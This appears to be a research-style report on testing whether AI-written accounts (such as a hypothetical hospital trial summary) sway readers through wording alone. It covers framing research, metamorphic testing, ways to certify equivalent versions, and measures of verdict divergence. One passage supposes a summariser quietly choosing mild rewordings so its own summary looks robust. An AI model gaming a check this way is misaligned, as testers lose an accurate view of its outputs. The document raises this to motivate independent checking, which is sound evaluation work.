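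These studies show that speakers leave hints and that listeners pick them up, but not that the hints cause framing effects. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that tested whether they do. In it, 414 students imagined that they were recruiting for a college basketball team and had found a player whose performance was "quite unusual". A control group read either that the player made 40% of shots or that the player missed 60%, and rated the player's value to the team. A second group also read one of the two wordings but, instead of rating the player, estimated how a typical high school player performs. A third group read both figures and an estimate from one member of the second group, then rated the player.

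| Group | Measure | "Made 40%" | "Missed 60%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | Rating of the player, 0 to 10 | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimators | Typical player's share of shots made | 42% | 49% |
| Readers of both figures and an estimate | Rating of the player, 0 to 10 | 5.50 | 4.46 |

The last row splits people by the wording that the *estimator* had read. Everyone in that row read the same description of the player, and only the estimate of what is typical varied. The gap was still 1.04 points, compared with 1.51 in the control group, and the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant.

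This is good evidence that inferences can produce a framing effect without any difference in wording, but weaker evidence that they produce most of the usual effect. The third group received the estimate as a stated fact, whereas an ordinary reader forms only a vague impression of what is typical. Leong and colleagues also acknowledge that the phrase "quite unusual" may have amplified the inference, since it implies that the typical player is far from 40%.

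If people use the wording to guess what is typical, those who already know should be less affected by it. To test this, their second experiment asked 364 online participants to rate a potential NBA recruit described as having either made 60% or missed 40% of his free throws, a poor record at that level. Participants then took a six-question quiz on the NBA. The fitted gap in ratings between the two wordings was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong and 0.56 for people who got every question right. Basketball knowledge made almost no difference to the gap in a second problem, about a medical treatment that 85% of patients survive or from which 15% die, where it was 2.46 points at the lowest quiz score and 2.38 at the highest. However, the pattern held only for women, since men showed no framing effect in the basketball problem at any level of knowledge.

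Fisher builds these results into the last version of her principle. A person should evaluate a thing in the same way under two descriptions unless one of the following holds:

- She does not know that the descriptions, as she interprets them in context, share an object. She thinks they might refer to things with different properties, and those properties would justify different evaluations.
- She does not know that the object's context is the same under both descriptions. She thinks the contexts might differ, and that difference would justify different evaluations.

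The second exception covers the recruiter who reads "made 40%" and infers that most players do worse. Fisher concludes that many supposed framing effects may not violate description invariance, and that researchers should rule out such inferences before calling anyone irrational.

In a frame-invariance test, a missing fact can produce a divergence that looks like pure sensitivity to wording. The hospital account does not mention how many patients staff saw within four hours before the tool arrived. A manager who doesn't know what is normal may take "540 of the 600 within four hours" as a sign of improvement and "60 waited longer" as a sign of trouble. A tester can check this by adding the earlier figure to every version. If the verdicts then converge, readers had been using the wording to fill the gap, and the simplest repair is to supply the figure. If the verdicts still diverge, the gap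 was not the main cause.

### Values that leave the question open

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further than Fisher, arguing that people can know that two descriptions refer to the same act and still be rational in valuing it differently under each. His best-known example is Agamemnon, who must either sacrifice his daughter, as the goddess Artemis demands, or abandon his fleet. Agamemnon prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People, but he also prefers Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter. He knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. On Bermúdez's view, each description brings out real reasons that the other hides, and a person who takes a hard decision seriously should respond to all of them.

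Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that these preferences hold only when other things are equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea isn't inconsistent if he turns down an expensive, watery coffee. Similarly, Agamemnon can generally prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter and still conclude that, all things considered, he should go through with the sacrifice in this case. That conclusion doesn't depend on what he calls the act, so description invariance still holds.

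Lau treats Bermúdez's examples of self-control similarly. If a person resists temptation by redescribing a later reward as a victory over temptation, she had left the value of that victory out of her original valuation, and the new description helped her correct it. The same could happen with a summary. A manager who reads the loss version, about the 60 patients who waited, may think of their discomfort for the first time. In that case the new wording has improved his judgment, and his verdict ought to change. But he should then keep the new verdict when he rereads the original.

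Mandel's more basic objection, in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* (2022), is that Bermúdez gives only passing attention to whether the wordings in framing experiments are equivalent. If they are not, we can't learn anything from the experiments about framing effects, or therefore about human rationality. This is a fair criticism of conclusions that rest on the disease problem, but it has less force against the case of Agamemnon, who is certain that the two descriptions refer to the same act.

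Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, offer the version of Bermúdez's idea that is most useful to a tester. They agree with him that framing effects can be rational, but they give a more general reason. Standard decision theory assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or values them exactly equally. They consider this unreasonable. A person may think a mug is worth somewhere between $5 and $10 without there being an exact price at which she would be indifferent between the mug and the money. Her values are imprecise, and rationality doesn't require her to make them precise.

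Suppose the hospital's managers know that staff saw 80% of patients within four hours before the tool and 90% with it, and that costs rose 8%. One manager thinks each extra percentage point of patients seen on time justifies a cost increase of somewhere between 0.5% and 1%, so the ten-point improvement justifies an increase of somewhere between 5% and 10%. If costs had risen by 4%, she should keep the tool, and if they had risen by 12%, she should drop it. At 8%, her values don't settle the choice, and they still wouldn't if the increase were slightly smaller, at 7.5%. If she keeps the tool after reading about gains and would have dropped it after reading about losses, neither verdict is a mistake.

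Values can also conflict. Sher and McKenzie borrow an example from Sartre, of a young man torn between looking after his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. He accepts both duties but has no higher principle for choosing between them, so a description that reminds him of one may decide his choice. A manager who cares about both patients and nurses may likewise have no settled way to weigh a longer wait against fewer interruptions on the ward. Sher and McKenzie concede that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to resolve such conflicts rationally, so it is hard to say whether such a framing effect reflects good judgment or mere suggestibility.

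McKenzie and colleagues asked participants who had answered both forms of the disease problem to rate the statement that it is reasonable to answer the two forms differently. The average rating was 0.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, close to neutral. Reading an argument that different descriptions can highlight different legitimate goals, alongside an argument for invariance, barely changed the ratings. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a demanding comprehension question.

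A manager whose values don't settle a decision makes no error when the wording sways her, but the wording still matters because whoever wrote the account has in effect decided for her. The effect matters little for one manager and one tool. If a single AI system writes such accounts for several hundred hospitals and always reports gains, however, it will push every undecided manager in the same direction. A tester can recognise this kind of divergence by changing the facts. The divergence should be largest when the decision is close and fade as the cost falls to 4% or climbs to 12%. If the wording still sways managers at those extremes, imprecise values can't be the explanation.

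### When a coin chooses the wording

Information leakage complicates any test that assigns versions at random because, as McKenzie and colleagues note, random assignment makes the wording uninformative. A manager who reads "60 waited longer" may infer that 60 is a lot for such a hospital. Her inference would be reasonable in ordinary life, but here a coin toss determined the wording, so the inference has no basis. The test therefore measures how strongly readers respond to the wording, but not whether they were right to respond to the original.

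The original account is different because a writer who had access to the source chose its wording, so the tester can also check whether the source supports what that wording implied. If it does, the wording informed its readers, and if the source contradicts the implication, the wording misled them. This argument is an inference from the research on leakage, and nobody appears to have published it in full. Yeo comes closest, arguing that a doctor who says "10 die" states a truth but misleads patients who understand "at least 10". His case concerns readers who take a number as a minimum, whereas the argument here concerns what readers take to be normal.

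Suppose the hospital's full report gives an earlier figure of 80%. The sentence "staff saw 540 of the 600 within four hours" implied that 90% was a good result, and the report supports this. If the earlier figure was 95% instead, the sentence is still true and would still pass a check of factual consistency, but readers who took it as good news would be wrong, because the result had worsened. The loss version would have served them better. The test might find the same gap of 20 percentage points between the groups in both cases, so the two can only be told apart by checking the source.

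In practice, the check would often be inconclusive, because a source may contain no earlier figure to show whether the implication is right or wrong. Calling the implication misleading would then be too strong. However, a summary that *stated* that 90% was unusually high would fail a factual-consistency check against such a source, and there is some reason to treat a strong hint the same way.

The tester also needs to find out what readers infer rather than guess. Like the estimators in the basketball experiment, a separate group could read the original account and estimate the share of patients that a typical hospital sees within four hours. If they estimate 80% and the source gives 95%, the gap measures how far the wording misled them. Implied approval is harder to check this way, because a source can support the impression that the writer thinks well of the tool only if it contains an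 overall assessment, and many sources are bare records.

Part of a framing effect may involve no inference about the writer. Leong and colleagues discuss an older theory that "lean" has pleasanter associations than "fat", and another that positive wording leads people to think of favourable evidence first. They consider inference the best explanation of the overall research but do not rule out a contribution from these other processes. Evaluators cannot check a pleasant association against a source. A tester could estimate the share of the effect that involves no inference by telling half of the evaluators that a coin flip decided the wording. These evaluators would have no reason to treat the wording as a hint, so any remaining divergence among them would probably have another cause.

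The largest uncertainty is whether AI systems leave the same hints in their wording as people do. The evidence for these hints comes from human speakers, who tend to say "made" when a player makes more shots than most. A language model trained on human writing may have picked up the habit, or it may lean towards gains whatever the source contains, as the very positive hotel summaries on TripAdvisor might suggest. A model that always reports gains will match the source whenever the news is good, so the tester would have to compare many accounts of improving and worsening results rather than check one at a time. If a model writes "540 within four hours" equally often whether the earlier figure was 80% or 95%, its choice of wording doesn't tell readers whether results improved, even when what they infer is true.

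## How are equivalent versions of an account made and checked?

The first two steps of a frame-invariance test are writing the versions and confirming that they are equivalent. Both follow an approach that software testers developed in the 1990s. This approach is harder to apply to language, because a small rewording can change a fact without anyone noticing.

### The origin in software testing

Testers usually check a program by comparing its output with a known correct answer, but for some programs nobody has the answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest is impractical in a large network. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program again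 with the endpoints swapped. If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the true distance.

Chen and colleagues point out that the swap doesn't work if some links run only one way. In a city with one-way streets, for example, the way back can be longer. Anyone using such a test has to know beforehand that the change should make no difference.

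Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form. Let *f* be the system under test and x₁ to xₙ its inputs. A *metamorphic relation* is an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

R_i is a relation between the inputs, and R_o is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The tester reports a fault when R_i is true and R_o is false. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a program that squares numbers, which should give the same output for 3 and −3.

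In a frame-invariance test, x₁ is the account, x₂ is a version of it, and *f* gives the evaluator's verdict. If the two texts state the same facts (R_i), the verdicts must match (R_o). Certifying a version means checking that R_i holds. If it doesn't, the implication is true whatever the verdicts are, so the pair can't reveal a fault.

This test differs from ordinary software testing in two ways. First, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition of correct behaviour, so any violation indicates a fault. Matching verdicts are not strictly necessary, because a reasonable evaluator may draw an inference from the choice of wording (information leakage) or have values that don't settle the question. Second, *f* here is the evaluator, although the tester mainly wants to learn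 about the account. The comparison works in the same way, but a mismatch needs more interpretation than a wrong distance does.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that helped bring metamorphic testing to language models. One of its three types of test is the *invariance test*, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the correct label and expects the model's prediction to stay the same. For example, a customer's tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba should get the same sentiment label if "Canada" replaces "Cuba". Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the tests that switched locations.

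Invariance tests don't require correct labels or access to the model's internals, so a tester can use them on human evaluators too. CheckList pairs them with directional tests, in which the prediction should change in a known way.

### What each transformation must hold fixed

The hospital account had four sentences: "A hospital tried an AI scheduling tool with 600 patients. Staff saw 540 of the 600 within four hours. Costs rose 8%. Nurses reported fewer interruptions." Each transformation can produce an acceptable or faulty version.

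| Transformation | Valid | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the last sentence | Nurses said that they had fewer interruptions. | Nurses had fewer interruptions. |
| Reordering of the whole account | A hospital tried an AI scheduling tool with 600 patients. Nurses reported fewer interruptions. Costs rose 8%. Staff saw 540 of the 600 within four hours. | Costs rose 8%. A hospital tried an AI scheduling tool with 600 patients. Staff saw 540 of the 600 within four hours. Nurses reported fewer interruptions. |
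| Gain/loss reframing of the second sentence | Of the 600, 60 waited longer than four hours. | Staff did not see 60 of the 600. |

A paraphrase must keep every claim, quantity, hedge and attribution. The faulty paraphrase drops an attribution, so it presents what nurses reported as established fact. A manager who distrusts self-reports could reasonably be more impressed by it than by the original. Replacing "540 patients" with "more than 500" would be true but less precise, and replacing "raised costs" with "may have raised costs" would weaken the claim.

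*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) includes a checklist for rewording scientific sentences. A writer using it checks whether the new sentence covers a wider population, drops a condition, changes the tense, strengthens a word such as "some", removes a hedge or extends the claim to another field. "AI scheduling raises hospital costs by 8%" fails several of these checks because the account describes one tool in one trial at one hospital and doesn't state that the tool caused the increase.

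Synonyms also need care because they can differ in strength. Zheng and colleagues use "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" to illustrate a change that should preserve a sentiment label. This works if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but "excellent" is stronger praise and deserves a higher rating out of ten. Cho and colleagues make the same point about replacing "great" with "superb". The difference also matters when a tester asks for approval or rejection, because a slightly stronger word may change a close decision.

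A reordering must make the same claims as the original and keep any order that shows time, cause or reference. The faulty reordering keeps all four original sentences unaltered, but suggests that costs rose before the trial and perhaps prompted it. Opening with "Staff saw 540 of the 600" would cause another problem, because the reader wouldn't know who "the 600" were.

Some reorderings preserve a text's meaning and others change it. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. Several treat shuffled sentences as equivalent, but another treats a change in the order of actions as a change of meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues draw a similar distinction within sentences. "Is Nicole related to Heather?" means the same with the names swapped, but "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" doesn't.

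A tester can make more sentences movable by replacing pronouns and words like "then" with names and dates in every version. If the sentence about the trial stays first, the hospital account has six orders, and the tester can use them all. An account with ten movable sentences has more than 3.6 million orders, so the tester has to draw a sample.

Gain/loss reframing requires a fixed total that divides into exactly two parts, so that each part determines the other. The faulty version in the table drops the time limit and so implies that 60 patients never saw anyone.

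Many figures can't be reframed in this way. An 8% rise in costs isn't part of a stated total, so rewriting it as "savings fell 8%" would invent a fact. Similarly, "70% were satisfied" doesn't mean that 30% were dissatisfied, since some people may have had no opinion. CheckList treats questions about becoming "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative" as duplicates. That may be close enough for a question-and-answer website, but a strict certifier should reject the pair because a neutral person is neither positive nor negative.

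The valid loss version still depends on no patient having left early, which the account doesn't state. The safest repair is to check that this is true and then add "No patient left early" to every version. The test then applies to a slightly amended account, which is better than comparing two texts that might not be equivalent.

### Entailment and matched lists of claims

The strictest definition of equivalence is entailment in both directions. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. If a version adds a fact, the original doesn't entail it, and if a version loses a fact, it doesn't entail the original. Researchers estimate entailment with models trained for the task. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), a rewording had to score above 0.75 in both directions, and model judges also had to agree that it asked the same thing as the original.

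Asking a writer for a paraphrase does not guarantee equivalence in this sense. In the corpus of *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found that the two sentences entailed each other in only 64% of the pairs they called paraphrases. In 28% of the pairs, only one sentence entailed the other, and in 8% neither did. In one pair without entailment, the sentences were nearly identical, but one described getting something and the other having a higher chance of getting it.

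Entailment models also make mistakes about hedges and attributions, which a paraphrase must preserve. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that they often treat reported speech, accusations and expected events as facts. Given a sentence about a man who anticipated cold weather on his trip, a model can give a high score to a statement that assumes the cold weather arrived. Such a model might classify "Nurses reported fewer interruptions" as entailing "Nurses had fewer interruptions". The check in the other direction could catch the error, since the second sentence doesn't mention a report, but only if the model detects the difference.

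Some researchers use similarity scores instead, which are easier to compute but weaker evidence of equivalence. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded prompts had an average similarity of 0.93, well above a common threshold of 0.80. However, *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) notes that training a model to measure similarity doesn't teach it to recognize equivalence. Such a model would probably score "Staff saw 540 of the 600" and "Staff saw 450 of the 600" as very similar, despite the different counts.

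A certifier can also break both texts into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and match the two lists. For the hospital, the list would include the trial, the 600 patients, the 540 seen within four hours, the rise in costs and the nurses' reports. An unmatched claim shows which fact the version added or lost, which an entailment score for the whole text doesn't.

The lists need checking too, because a claim missing from both would never show up as a mismatch. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets three requirements for a list of claims. The source must entail every claim, the list must cover all the verifiable information in the source, and each claim must keep its original meaning when it stands alone. *DecMetrics* (2025) tests coverage by merging the claims and estimating whether they entail the original text.

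Comparing lists of claims can fail even when the lists are accurate. A plain list doesn't record order, so the faulty reordering would pass because all its claims match. A list limited to verifiable facts would also leave out the "unfortunately" in front of "costs rose 8%", although it adds an opinion. In a gain/loss pair, the figures 540 and 60 don't match directly, so the certifier has to do the subtraction and confirm that the total is the same.

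### Models and people as certifiers

Most recent projects ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* splits this into separate questions, including whether the facts are identical and whether the scope is broader, narrower or the same. This makes the model less likely to accept a fluent sentence based on a general impression.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives some of the most detailed error rates. Two models judged 529 reviews that had been edited to change the opinion of either the food or the service. Human labels showed that 89 of the edits had failed. Requiring both models to approve an edit removed 84% of these failures and raised the share of correct edits from 83% among all the edits to 94% among those accepted. But the models also rejected half of the edits that the labels counted as correct, partly because of poor fluency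 or other changes of meaning that the labels didn't cover.

The researchers also planted errors to see which ones the models would miss. Both models accepted reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled text in at most 10% of cases, but they accepted minor changes of fact in 52% to 88% of cases. These rates overstate how poorly the models detect errors, because the acceptance rule was designed to allow small changes of meaning and some of the planted errors were trivial. But a certifier for a frame-invariance test needs a stricter rule, because a small change in a waiting time or a cost could cause a small change in verdicts.

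Other projects report far fewer failures. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a GPT-4o judge found only five changes of meaning in 2,400 rewritten test items. GPT-4o had also produced the paraphrases, so it was partly checking its own work. Human annotators agreed with the judge 94% of the time, but about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so even a judge that approved everything would usually have been right. The researchers sensibly mixed some deliberately bad paraphrases into the human annotators' task to check whether they were paying attention.

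People usually check the models' work. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) had three annotators independently compare 328 reworded instructions for AI agents with the originals, and counted 319 of them (97.3%) as preserving the task. The annotators belonged to the researchers' group but did not know which answer would favour the benchmark. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) had people check about 1,250 reworded questions that a panel of models had unanimously approved. The human checkers agreed with the models in more than 92% of cases on each of the four datasets, and in at least 95% on three of them.

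These are good results for single questions and instructions, but an account may have many sentences, and one faulty sentence spoils the version. If each of 20 reworded sentences had a 97.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole version would be right only 58% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because rewording a summary may be easier or harder than rewording an instruction. Still, it suggests that people should check long accounts sentence by sentence, and that the tester shouldn't change more sentences than necessary.

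### A verifier with a looser standard

The instructions given to a verifier matter as much as its accuracy. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) introduces FrameRef, a dataset built from 191,817 short factual claims. One model restated each claim in five styles: authoritative, consensus, emotional, sensationalist and prestige. A second model decided whether each restatement kept the main assertion. Overall, 92.0% passed, ranging from 80.8% for the consensus style to 97.2% for the authoritative style.

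The consensus style probably did worst because adding "it is widely acknowledged that" turns a claim about the world into a claim about what people believe, which might be true even when the original is false.

A restatement can pass this check without being equivalent to the original. The writing model's prompt prohibited adding or removing facts, but the verifier's prompt allowed extra information to support the style, as long as the restatement answered the same yes-or-no question as the original. In the published samples, the original claim is that guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The authoritative version attributes this claim to a widely recognised authority. The emotional version calls Vaughan legendary and gives his birthplace only as Texas. If he had been born in Houston, the original would be false but the emotional version would still be true.

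The looser standard suits FrameRef, which studies how presentation affects belief in false claims. In a check with 120 participants and 2,400 judgments, acceptance of false claims varied with the style (p = 0.038), while acceptance of true claims didn't vary reliably. This result can't isolate the effect of wording, because an appeal to authority gives readers an additional reason to believe a claim. In a frame-invariance test of the hospital account, the certifier would have to reject "experts confirm that costs rose 8%", even though adding "experts confirm" leaves the main assertion unchanged.

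### How faulty versions distort the results

Cho and colleagues show how often errors of this kind lead to false alarms. They implemented 36 of the relations in their catalogue and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, which broke the expected relation 18% of the time. They then reviewed a sample of violations by hand (937 according to the paper's introduction, 967 according to its results section) and confirmed about 62% as real faults.

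The sample included up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation. Rare kinds of violation therefore count as much as common ones, and the rate among all violations may differ from 62%.

Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. In one case, a simulated misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing free-form answers, where "unknown" and a longer phrase with the same meaning could count as different. A frame-invariance test with approve-or-reject answers mostly avoids this comparison problem, but faulty transformations can still cause false alarms.

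Repeating a test doesn't remove errors in the transformation. When Cho and colleagues ran each failed test ten times in total, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty transformations appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. Adding evaluators doesn't correct a faulty version either, and a large sample only makes the misleading result look more certain.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, offer a way to count the different ways in which a test can fail. Their system writes tests for language models that score texts on qualities such as faithfulness and professionalism. A test case is valid only if it meets three conditions:

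- The test fits the purpose. Changing a text's layout should not affect a faithfulness score but may affect a professionalism score. In the hospital example, reordering should not affect whether to keep the tool, though it could affect a rating of how well the account reads.
- The text carries out the test. If the tester asks for a loss version and the writer still reports that staff saw 540 patients on time, nothing has been tested.
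- The expected relation applies to this case. A writer may correctly change "540 within four hours" to "60 waited longer", but if a dozen patients went home, the verdicts need not match.

The chance that a case is valid is the product of three probabilities:

Pr(valid) = Pr(fits) × Pr(carried out, given that it fits) × Pr(relation applies, given both)

The formula doesn't assume that the conditions are independent, since each probability covers only the cases that met the earlier conditions. Ludwick and Hsiao compared their system with the one in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which uses a fixed library of human-written tests, including a paraphrase test.

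| Condition | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| The test fits the purpose | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| The text carries out the test | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| The expected relation applies | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.606 |

In both systems, more than a third of the potential cases were invalid. SANE lost most of its cases because the writing model, Claude Opus 5, did not make the requested change. These figures are estimates, because the judgments came from majority votes among three runs of GPT-5.2, and the researchers did not measure that panel's error rate against human annotators.

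In a frame-invariance test, invalid versions can understate a real framing effect or create a false one. If loss wording lowers approval by 20 percentage points but 30% of the supposed loss versions still report gains, the measured drop will be about 14 points, and the account will look more stable than it is. If wording has no effect but one version in ten accidentally changes a fact, and that change lowers approval by 30 points, the average drop will be 3 points, all of it spurious. A certifier who checks only for changed facts will catch the second error but miss the first.

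### Who should write the versions?

The summariser that wrote the account could easily produce the equivalent versions too, but it might, deliberately or not, choose ones that are unlikely to change the verdicts. For example, it might replace a few words but keep the same order and still describe outcomes as gains rather than losses. The summary would then seem robust because nobody had tried the wording most likely to change the verdicts.

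It is safer to have different models or people write the account, write its equivalent versions, certify them and give the verdicts. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* used GPT-4.1-mini to write rewordings and two other models to judge them. Ludwick and Hsiao left Claude Opus 5 out of their main ranking of judges because it had written the tests. Cho and colleagues, however, used Hermes 2 both as one of their three tested models and to write the more complex transformations, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

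Fixed rules also limit the writer's freedom. The tester can require a loss version of every figure that divides into two known parts, and can pick orders at random from all the permissible ones. Paraphrase leaves the writer more choice, so the tester should also set a minimum amount of change. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* checked that its variants were similar in meaning but shared few words.

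A strict certifier can make the test easier too. The two models in *Decodability Is Not Validity* rejected half of the correct edits. If a certifier rejects mainly the versions that depart furthest from the original wording, the evaluators will see only the mildest ones. To look for this, the tester can have people review a sample of the rejected versions. Another check, from *Same Question, Different Answers*, is to repeat the analysis with progressively stricter filters. If the divergence stays about the same, loose rewording probably isn't its cause.

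Searching for the versions that produce the largest divergence can reveal an account's weak points, but it also tends to pick out versions with errors that the certifier missed, because changed facts move verdicts too. The certifier should therefore finish before anyone collects verdicts, as the annotators of the reworded agent instructions did. A tester who later rechecks the pairs with the largest divergence should also recheck as many pairs with little or no divergence, because some of those may barely differ in wording.

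## How is the divergence between verdicts measured?

Once a certifier has approved the versions, the tester collects verdicts and measures the *divergence*, the difference between verdicts on different versions of one account. The simplest measure is the gap between two groups' approval rates. Two groups rarely give identical answers even when they read identical text, so the tester must also find out how large a gap would appear without any rewording.

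### One version each, or several?

In a *between-subject* design, such as the 1981 disease problem, each evaluator reads only one version, so nobody can adjust their answer to match one they gave to another wording. But the tester never learns what a manager who read the loss version would have decided after reading the original. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong object that all earlier experiments on moral framing used this design, which they think can't accurately measure the extent of the effects by itself.

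In a *within-subject* design, each evaluator reads several versions, so the tester can see who changes their verdict. The design is also more precise because it compares each person with themselves. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of attitudes to automated nuclear weapons, cites a comparison in which within-subject designs had standard errors 20% to 58% lower. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A researcher would need roughly 1.6 to 5.7 times as many people to get the same improvement by increasing the sample size.

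A manager who judges more than one text may want to be consistent, which can hide the effect of the wording. The manager may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and give that answer. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) adds that the first text may influence how the manager reads the next one and make the judgments more alike, or the contrast between the texts may push the judgments apart.

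Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave students within-subject versions of classic experiments and asked them to guess the hypothesis, which they generally couldn't do. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, tested the usual ways of disguising the link between two versions, such as filler questions and delays. They measured framing effects without any disguise and found no convincing evidence that disguise helped. The ground beef experiment also found a framing effect among people who read both descriptions. A within-subject design can therefore detect framing effects, but if it finds none, the evaluators may have remembered their first answer.

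A tester with several accounts can combine the designs. One manager reads the original version of the hospital account and the loss version of an account of a school trial, while another manager reads the other version of each. Nobody sees two versions of the same account, but the tester still gets more than one verdict from each manager and can tell lenient managers from strict ones.

### Models as evaluators

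A language model can read each version without remembering the others. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports a framing experiment on ChatGPT in which each trial began in a new window, so that earlier questions couldn't affect the answer. The tester can thus see each change of verdict, as in a within-subject design, without the model's earlier answers pushing it to be consistent.

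However, if a model would keep the tool in 130 of 200 runs, that split shows how one evaluator varies, not how 200 managers would decide. Further runs won't show whether a different model or a person responds to the wording in the same way.

A service that receives the same request twice may also return a saved reply, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, notes that this could have lowered his measurements and suggests adding a short, meaningless string to each request to prevent it. In a frame-invariance test, this could inflate the apparent effect of wording, because a repeat of the original request might get a saved reply while a reworded version wouldn't.

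### Flip rate and distance

When the same evaluator judges two texts, the natural measure is the *flip rate*, the share of cases where the two verdicts differ. If a model judges 100 accounts in two versions each and changes its verdict on 12, the flip rate is 12%.

Ayyagari compares every pair of runs on the same text. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If the model favors keeping the tool in nine runs and dropping it in one, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, which gives a flip rate of 20%. An even split gives 25 disagreeing pairs, or 56%.

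A flip rate doesn't record the direction of the changes, so *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) sorts flips by type, such as "neutral" to "biased" and "biased" to "neutral". For the hospital, the tester would count keep-to-drop and drop-to-keep changes separately. The difference between the two counts shows whether a version favours one verdict, and their sum shows how unstable the verdicts are.

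When different people read different versions, there are no individual flips to count, so the tester compares the two distributions of verdicts. Let P(v) and Q(v) be the shares of each group that give verdict v. The *L1 distance* adds up the absolute differences over all the possible verdicts, and the *total variation distance* is half of it:

L1 = Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

TV = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Suppose managers can also ask for more information. After reading the original, 50% would keep the tool, 20% would drop it and 30% would ask. After reading the loss version, the shares are 35%, 25% and 40%. The differences are 15, 5 and 10 percentage points, so the L1 distance is 30 points. The total variation distance is half that, 15 points. Halving avoids counting each changed verdict twice, as a drop in one share and a rise in another. With only two possible verdicts, the total variation distance is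 the gap between the approval rates.

For ratings out of ten, the tester can also compare the means. The means can be close or even identical when the total variation distance is at its maximum of 100%, which happens whenever no rating appears in both groups. For example, if everyone who reads one version gives a 7 and everyone who reads another gives a 6, the means differ by one point. If everyone in one group gives a 5 while the other group splits evenly between 2 and 8, the means are identical. The tester should therefore report both measures for ratings.

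Chance also inflates total variation distance more when there are more possible answers. If two groups of 200 read the same text and use all ten ratings equally often on average, the expected distance is about 12 percentage points.

### The noise floor

The *noise floor* is how much verdicts diverge when evaluators read the identical text again. Part of any difference between versions may be this noise, and the only way to measure how much is to have evaluators reread the same text.

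Language models have a noise floor even at a *temperature* of zero, where they should always choose the most likely next word. Ayyagari had four models compare pairs of answers ten times under identical conditions, and flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the model and benchmark. He suspects small rounding differences that arise when servers process requests together, but he did not isolate the cause.

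The noise also varies from case to case. The main model in Ayyagari's study had a flip rate of 4.9% on one benchmark, but about 40% on the comparisons where it changed its verdict at least once. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates for GPT-4o-mini ranging from 0% on some questions to 46% on another. A tester should therefore measure the noise on the accounts under test rather than use a figure from elsewhere.

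Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, built the repetition into their design. They asked models which of two answers to a question was better, sent each original question twice, and then changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. Their measure is the *excess*:

excess = flip rate after the change − flip rate on repetition

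In their worked example, a model changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and the altered text by itself would change 20. Chance also reverses about 2 of those 20 changes and adds about 8 among the other 80 verdicts, so the researcher observes 18 + 8 = 26 changes. Subtracting the 10 expected by chance leaves an excess of 16 points, which understates the true effect of 20. The excess can't overstate the effect as long as chance changes verdicts equally often on both texts. A rewording that made the decision harder could break that condition.

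Leaving out the repetition can reverse a comparison between models. Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary language models alongside typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The median typed model looked more robust than the median language model of 2026 in eight of eleven tests by raw flip rate, but in only three by the excess over repetition. The language models had repeated about 91% to 98% of their verdicts on one of the two sets of questions, so many of their flips were noise, while the typed models rarely changed a verdict by chance.

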